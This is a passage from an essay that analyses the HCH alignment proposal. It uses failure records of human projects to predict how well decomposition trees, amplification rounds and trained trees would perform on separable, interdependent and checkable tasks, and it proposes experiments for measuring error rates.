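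Many tasks don't need every part to be right. If Hugh asks a tree to translate 100 letters and gets about 99 good translations and one bad one, that is a success by most standards. If he can recognise a correct final answer, he can also run the whole tree again after a failure. A tree that succeeds 37 percent of the time will succeed at least once in five attempts about 90 percent of the time, provided the attempts don't fail for the same reason.

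### Predictions by version and task

Since nobody knows *r*, *c* or *k*, the corrected record supports at most a ranking, which depends on the version of HCH and on what the task demands. In a separable task, such as finding every lease in an archive that contains a certain clause, an error in one part stays in that part. In an interdependent task, such as planning a pension reform, the parts have to fit together. A checkable task has an answer that is much easier to verify than to find, such as a proof that a computer can check. Checkable tasks may also be interdependent, so the last column below covers any task with a reliable check, and the middle column covers only interdependent tasks without one.

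| Version | Separable | Interdependent, no reliable check | Checkable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal HCH | Far better than human projects, except where Hugh has a blind spot | Very uncertain, with some confident wrong answers | Succeeds if any copy would find the answer, otherwise reports failure |
| Bounded tree | Better than human projects, if a node has time to understand its part | Worse than a small team with the same total hours | Good for as long as it can afford new attempts |
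| Trained tree | About as good as the model is at one part | Unreliable, and very sensitive to how the work is organised | The most promising use |

Ideal HCH gains most from the correction. Its remaining risk is mostly in the middle column, because Hugh can overlook a dependency even with unlimited labour. We can't tell from the record how often he would, and most disagreement about ideal HCH is about this question.

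Corrected base rates predict that a bounded tree will do worse than a small team on interdependent work, and this is the prediction most likely to surprise the tree's supporters. The tree has no conflicts of interest, but a small team that gets along has few, and the team's members can talk to each other and keep what they learn. The prediction would be wrong if people who worked in short shifts and saw only their own subquestions did as well as teams of five on design problems, given the same number of working hours. It applies less to strong HCH, where nodes can share notes and question one another.

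Predictions for trained trees can rely more on existing experiments than on the project record. Results with recursive language models and teams of coding agents are the basis for the last row of the table, but they will quickly become outdated as models improve. Training can also reintroduce incentive causes, so *r* may be much lower for a trained tree than for a tree of Hughs.

Amplification and distillation have their own version of the problem of size, because each round builds on the last. If every round has an independent 1 percent chance of introducing a flaw that later rounds preserve, a model has only a 37 percent chance of being free of such flaws after a hundred rounds. The developers have an advantage over Hugh, since they can stop after each round and test the new model on questions with known answers. They can also easily discard a bad round, whereas governments rarely tear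 down half-built bridges. This works while the developers can still judge the answers, but amplification is meant to produce models whose answers they can't judge.

### Is any human project close enough?

One could reject this exercise by arguing that no human project resembles a decomposition tree closely enough to belong to the same reference class, the set of past cases that a forecast relies on. Removing causes of failure from the project record to predict HCH would be like removing traffic accidents from a life table to predict how long people would live on the Moon. Traffic accidents would disappear, but nearly every other risk would change too, and there would be new risks that no life table on Earth includes.

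Projects differ a great deal even within one department. Between 1997 and 2017, 21 percent of the Pentagon's munitions and missile programmes breached a cost threshold, compared with 56 percent of its helicopter programmes. All four programmes for destroying chemical weapons breached one, which makes *S* zero, so the formula gives zero for any *r* below 1. In *Digging Out the Root Cause*, Shelton, Blickstein and colleagues (2014) found that programmes with Nunn-McCurdy breaches shared several causes, but thought each programme was different enough that policymakers should be wary of general remedies. Breach rates for helicopter programmes are a poor guide to missile programmes, and a worse one to fourteen copies of a man working out remainders.

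The objection correctly rules out using 29 or 61 percent as the chance that HCH will work. It is a much weaker reason not to use the record as a list of problems to look for, because an unnoticed dependency does the same damage whoever overlooked it. Anyone who accepts the objection must also give up the argument that HCH will probably work because it lacks the politics of human projects, since that argument uses the same reference class.

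Researchers can measure the remaining causes of failure directly by counting how often a child misreads a subquestion, a parent splits a question badly, or a fresh copy repeats a mistake. They can also test whether failures are independent. If trees with 10 parts succeed 90 percent of the time and failures in the parts are independent, trees with 100 parts should succeed about 35 percent of the time. A success rate of 60 percent would suggest that errors tend to occur together or that parents catch more of them in larger trees, while 10 percent would suggest that the parts interfere with one another.

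Experiments can also avoid Tsiatis's problem, because researchers can rerun a tree with one cause removed, which they can't do with a railway. They could run the tree normally on a set of questions, then rerun it with either the missing context or a split prepared by an expert, and count how many answers improve. Supplying both would show how often the two causes spoil the same answer. Researchers would need about 200 questions in each condition to reliably detect a rise in the success rate from 80 to 90 percent. That is affordable with AI models and expensive but possible with people.

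Rare errors are harder to measure than common ones. For a tree with 10,101 nodes to be free of errors 90 percent of the time without any checking, each node may fail only about once in 96,000 questions. Showing with reasonable confidence that nodes are that reliable would take nearly 300,000 questions without a mistake. Any realistic tree must therefore rely on its checks, and researchers would have to test those too. The test questions also need known answers, but people want HCH for questions without them. A tree that does well on old chemistry problems may still have a blind spot about a new one. People are no easier to test, because nobody can copy them.
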